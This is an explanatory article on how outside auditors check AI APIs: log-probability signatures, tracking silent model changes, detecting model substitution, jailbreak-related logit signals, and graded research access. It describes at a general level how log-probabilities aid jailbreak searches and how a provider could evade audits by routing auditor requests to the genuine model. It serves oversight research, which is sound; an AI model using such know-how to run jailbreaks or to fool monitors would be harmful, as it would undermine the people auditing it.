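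The signature is sensitive to small changes to the model. In a test on Pythia-70m, an open model, a response from one training checkpoint matched that checkpoint's signature but not those of the checkpoints just before and after it. An auditor could also use a signature to catch a company selling access to an open model whose licence forbids commercial use, even if a hidden prompt disguised the model's name. A match would be strong evidence, but the company could avoid one by fine-tuning the model slightly.

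Finlayson and colleagues argue that providers should keep the access these checks require. Customers who can detect changes have more reason to trust a provider, and auditors can run the checks without seeing the weights. They thought the harm to providers was limited, but their assessment leaves out jailbreak searches, which use log-probabilities directly. The audit and the attack need the same responses, so OpenAI's March 2024 restriction made both roughly 15 times as expensive.

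### Detecting silent changes

An auditor who only wants to know whether something has changed needs much less data. The method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* sends the letter "x", asks for one token of output, and records the list of log-probabilities. Because servers return slightly different numbers each time, the auditor repeats the request and averages each token's values. The test measures the average gap between the old and new values, then checks whether randomly reshuffling responses between the old and new groups produces gaps as large.

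Suppose a small update changes the logits in the restaurant review example from 3, 2 and 0 to 3, 2.05 and −0.05. The log-probabilities move by about 0.01, 0.04 and 0.06, and a few requests can reveal these changes if the server's own variation is small. The probability of "positive" falls only from 70.5% to 69.7%. An auditor who counted labels would need more than 10,000 answers from each version to detect the change reliably.

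The researchers tested the method on 290 altered copies of five small open models, some fine-tuned for only one step. They compared it with two tests that need only text, one based on 100 algebra questions and the other on 50-token answers to 25 prompts. In the table, accuracy is the probability that a test gives a higher score to a changed model than to an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The costs are for hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1's prices. The last row comes from a later experiment by Chauvin and colleagues on nine models.

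| Test | What it needs | Accuracy | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Top-K log-probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | Text | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparison of longer answers | Text | 0.670 | $146 |
| Border inputs | Text at a temperature near zero | 0.9 | $2.20 |

Log-probability tracking cost less than a two-thousandth as much as the algebra questions, though it was not clearly more accurate, since their margins of error overlap. The low cost let the researchers monitor 189 services from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, most of them unconfirmed. Of these, 34 were in models with downloadable weights, and none were in OpenAI's 19 services. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

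The border inputs in the last row give auditors back much of what they lose without log-probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues look for prompts after which two tokens tie as the most likely next token. Low-precision arithmetic makes exact ties common enough to find, though they would otherwise be extremely rare. At a temperature of zero, the server sometimes returns one token and sometimes the other. If an update then raises one token's logit by just 0.01, the server returns that token nearly every time, so an auditor can detect the change from a handful of answers.

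This method also needs a low temperature, because at a temperature of 1 the same update would raise the token's probability only from 50% to 50.25%. The newest Claude models reject changes to the temperature, as do OpenAI's reasoning models while reasoning is on. The method also needs the first token the model generates. Chauvin and colleagues could not use the method on two services that ran OpenAI's downloadable models, because the API withheld the reasoning and therefore the first token.

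Where the settings were available, the researchers found border inputs on 73% to 78% of 131 services, depending on how many prompts they tried and whether they paid for reasoning tokens. In a separate test, they monitored 53 services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One was at Together AI, whose public changelog confirms that the company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

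### Checking which model is answering

Monitoring can show that a service has changed since the auditor's first measurement, but not whether it was serving the advertised model to begin with. To check that, the auditor needs a trusted copy of that model to compare it with.

Text alone is weak evidence of quantization. When Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the answers of quantized models from those of the originals, accuracy stayed around 50%, no better than guessing. Similar classifiers had distinguished unrelated models about 98% of the time. Benchmark scores were also little help, since Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test and its quantized version scored 77.8%.

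Cai and colleagues consider log-probabilities the strongest check that needs no special hardware. But the same model gives slightly different values on different software and graphics processors. A dishonest provider could also refuse to return log-probabilities, or recognize an audit and send those requests to the genuine model.

Newer tests get more out of text by having the auditor calculate the probabilities. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares a service's answers with those of a fully accessible reference model. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test that runs the advertised model locally and measures how surprising it finds each answer. The surprise of a token, s, is its negative log-probability. For each position, the auditor also calculates the average surprise H that the model would expect from its own choices, and the variance σ². The score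 for the whole answer is

z = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²)

In the restaurant example, the expected surprise is 0.71. "Positive" has a surprise of 0.35 and "negative" 3.35, so an answer with many choices as unlikely as "negative" gets a high score.

Honest providers use different temperatures and hidden prompts, but these tend to shift the scores of all the answers together. The auditor therefore finds the temperature that brings the batch's scores closest to zero overall, then counts the answers that still score above 3. A substitute model tends to produce more such answers.

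With 200 requests, costing less than 16 cents, the test usually detected a provider that sent only 10% of requests to another model. It succeeded at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model and settings, and it falsely flagged each of 26 honest services at most 6.9% of the time. The three weaker results all involved the previous release of the advertised model, and in one of them the test detected nothing.

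The auditor needs the model's weights, so nobody outside the company can run this test on a closed model such as Claude or GPT-6. A trusted execution environment could fill that gap. This is a protected part of a processor that can prove which program and weights it is running, so a provider could show which model it was serving without returning more numbers. It reduced total output by less than 3% in Cai and colleagues' test with 64 simultaneous requests, but auditors would still depend on the provider choosing to install it.

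### Measurements that need probabilities

Some standard measures of a language model use its token probabilities instead of its written answers. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) gives the examples of cross-entropy and perplexity, which measure how well a model predicts a text. Cross-entropy is the average negative log-probability of the text's tokens, and perplexity is e raised to that number. If a model assigns probabilities of 50%, 25% and 10% to three successive tokens, the cross-entropy is 1.46 and the perplexity is 4.3, which means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 4.3 equally likely tokens.

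A researcher needs the token probabilities for a text they supply, not for one the model writes. OpenAI's API could return them in one request until 2023, when the company stopped callers from combining the echo setting with log-probabilities. With only a list of the 20 most likely tokens at each position, the researcher would have to send a separate request for each token of the text, and would get no value for any token outside the list.

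Calibration studies have a similar problem. They check whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, for example whether about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. With log-probabilities, a multiple-choice test of 1,000 questions takes 1,000 requests. Without them, a researcher could ask each question 20 times, but that takes 20,000 requests and measures confidence only in steps of five percentage points. Asking the model to state its confidence takes fewer requests, but the ratings can be very coarse.

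*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a safety test loses when only the top K log-probabilities are visible. At each token of a jailbreak attempt, the test subtracts the average logit of words typical of refusal, such as "Sorry", from the average for words typical of compliance, such as "Sure". A positive result means the model is leaning towards compliance. On four open models, a rule based on this signal stopped many harmful answers early and reduced the jailbreak success rate from 39.6% to 13.1%.

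The researchers then simulated an API that returns only the top K tokens, using Llama 3.1 8B and 60 attempts for each of three attacks. At K = 20, only one or two of the 51 refusal tokens (about 2% to 3%) remained visible. The resulting signal had almost no correlation with the original and matched it on which way the model was leaning only 52% to 58% of the time. Even at K = 200, the correlation ranged from 0.04 to 0.47.

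This result comes from one test on one small model, and the simulation dropped the missing tokens instead of estimating their values. Still, it shows that a top-20 list can be almost useless for studying why a jailbreak succeeds, even though it is enough to detect an unannounced change or guide a jailbreak search. Park and colleagues suggest recovering the missing values with logit bias, but providers have restricted that too.

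The effect of losing prefill is harder to quantify. FAR.AI's study of 50 downloadable models shows what researchers can learn with prefill. Outside researchers could not repeat that study on Claude Opus 4.6 or later models, though Anthropic's own automated auditor can still prefill them. A prefill can show how a model would behave if someone stole its weights, and whether its safety training affects more than the first few words of an answer. Those tests would be useful even if, as a provider could argue, their results exaggerate the present risk because customers cannot prefill these models either.

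### How much access a useful audit needs

Even if log-probabilities were restored, auditors would still lack some of the access they want. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) lists the techniques that each level of access permits. With text alone, an auditor can run test questions, write attacks by hand and try attacks found on other models. With probabilities, an auditor can also run searches guided by the model's confidence. Auditors need access to the model's internals to calculate precisely how each change to an input affects the output, to study what the model represents, or to fine-tune it and look for hidden abilities.

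For example, a model might change its answers to please conservative or liberal users. An auditor who sees only the model's text can try many questions and find no bias, but can't rule it out for questions they didn't try. Inspecting the model's internal vectors and finding no trace of the user's politics would be much stronger evidence against bias.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that text access is the minimum for an informative audit. Text access carries fewer risks than deeper access, works on any type of model, and tests the system as it behaves in use. The two positions are compatible, because the minimum for every audit may not be enough for a high-stakes one.

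Bucknall and Trager reviewed 66 papers on AI safety and interviewed 12 researchers about the access they needed. Much of the work on evaluating models' behaviour needed only their text output. None of the 19 papers on making models follow their users' preferences relied on an API alone, since most of that work requires fine-tuning. Abandoned projects don't appear in published papers, but the interviews give some indication of them. Seven of the 12 researchers, all with primary posts at universities, said that access often decided whether a project went ahead.

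### Graded access for vetted users

The main proposal for reconciling these interests is to give trusted researchers more access than ordinary customers. Bucknall and Trager recommend a separate research API that would return logits, let researchers choose the sampling method, keep old model versions available and permit fine-tuning. Researchers would get only the access their project needed, and would sign confidentiality agreements for the most sensitive kinds of access.

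Auditors could also study a model's internals without receiving a copy. Casper and colleagues describe a system in which auditors write their tests on a mock model and the provider then runs them on the real one. For the deepest access, auditors could work at the company's offices, as international inspectors do at nuclear facilities. Someone would still need to vet some requests, because certain combinations of internal values would let an auditor reconstruct the weights.

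The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models asks providers to give external evaluators "appropriate" access. It does not explain what that means in practice, so a provider could argue that text outputs alone are enough.

In 2026, external evaluators typically get limited access, technical information and time, even though companies increasingly rely on their results when deciding whether a model is safe to release. Public access has also narrowed. In March 2025, seven of the 11 providers that Cai and colleagues surveyed returned at least some log-probabilities, including OpenAI and Google's Vertex AI. OpenAI and Google have since withheld them from newer models. In 2025, 23% of the OpenRouter services that researchers studying log-probability tracking could reach returned log-probabilities. *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post, warns of a growing gap between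 what employees of AI companies and outside researchers can use.

Some graded access already exists, but it depends on commercial contracts rather than research needs. Anthropic, for example, shows Claude's full reasoning only to customers with an enterprise agreement.

One objection to vetting is that someone could steal or resell an approved account, but time limits and request limits would reduce the damage. A cap of 10,000 requests a day would not affect a monitor that sends one an hour. For one account at the cap, recovering the last layer of a model with a hidden dimension of 4,096, using top-5 lists and logit bias, would take about 28 years. With the 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic described in its distillation complaint, it would take about ten hours, so the cap works only if accounts are hard to obtain. The cap would also block Finlayson and colleagues' full audit and do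 little against jailbreak searches, which need far fewer requests.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence and security institute RUSI, recommends matching each type of access to its risks, making access expire, and providing a way to report incidents. These measures would limit how long a thief could use an account, but they would not undo a leak.

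Vetting may also favour well-known institutions, which can more easily show they are trustworthy and pay for secure facilities. Bucknall and Trager acknowledge that deciding who qualifies and what counts as research raises difficult questions of fairness. They suggest that a board independent of the company's own research should judge each project, while a larger group keeps more basic access. This arrangement would help newcomers only if basic access remained useful. The academics who monitored 189 services needed no special permission, because those services returned log-probabilities to every customer.

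If providers run the vetting, they choose their examiners and can turn away critics. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommends that policymakers create an access programme mediated by an independent party. It also asks companies to adopt legal protections for researchers and a fast appeals process, which would make it harder for a company to end an unwelcome study by closing the researcher's account. Casper and colleagues point to financial auditing, where US law sets rules on auditors' independence.

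Even an independent programme would not solve the problem of secret model substitution. A provider that knows which accounts belong to auditors can send their requests to the genuine model and everyone else's to a cheaper one. Auditors looking for substitution need to look like ordinary customers, so a short list of log-probabilities that anyone can request would be more useful to them than full logits on a special account.
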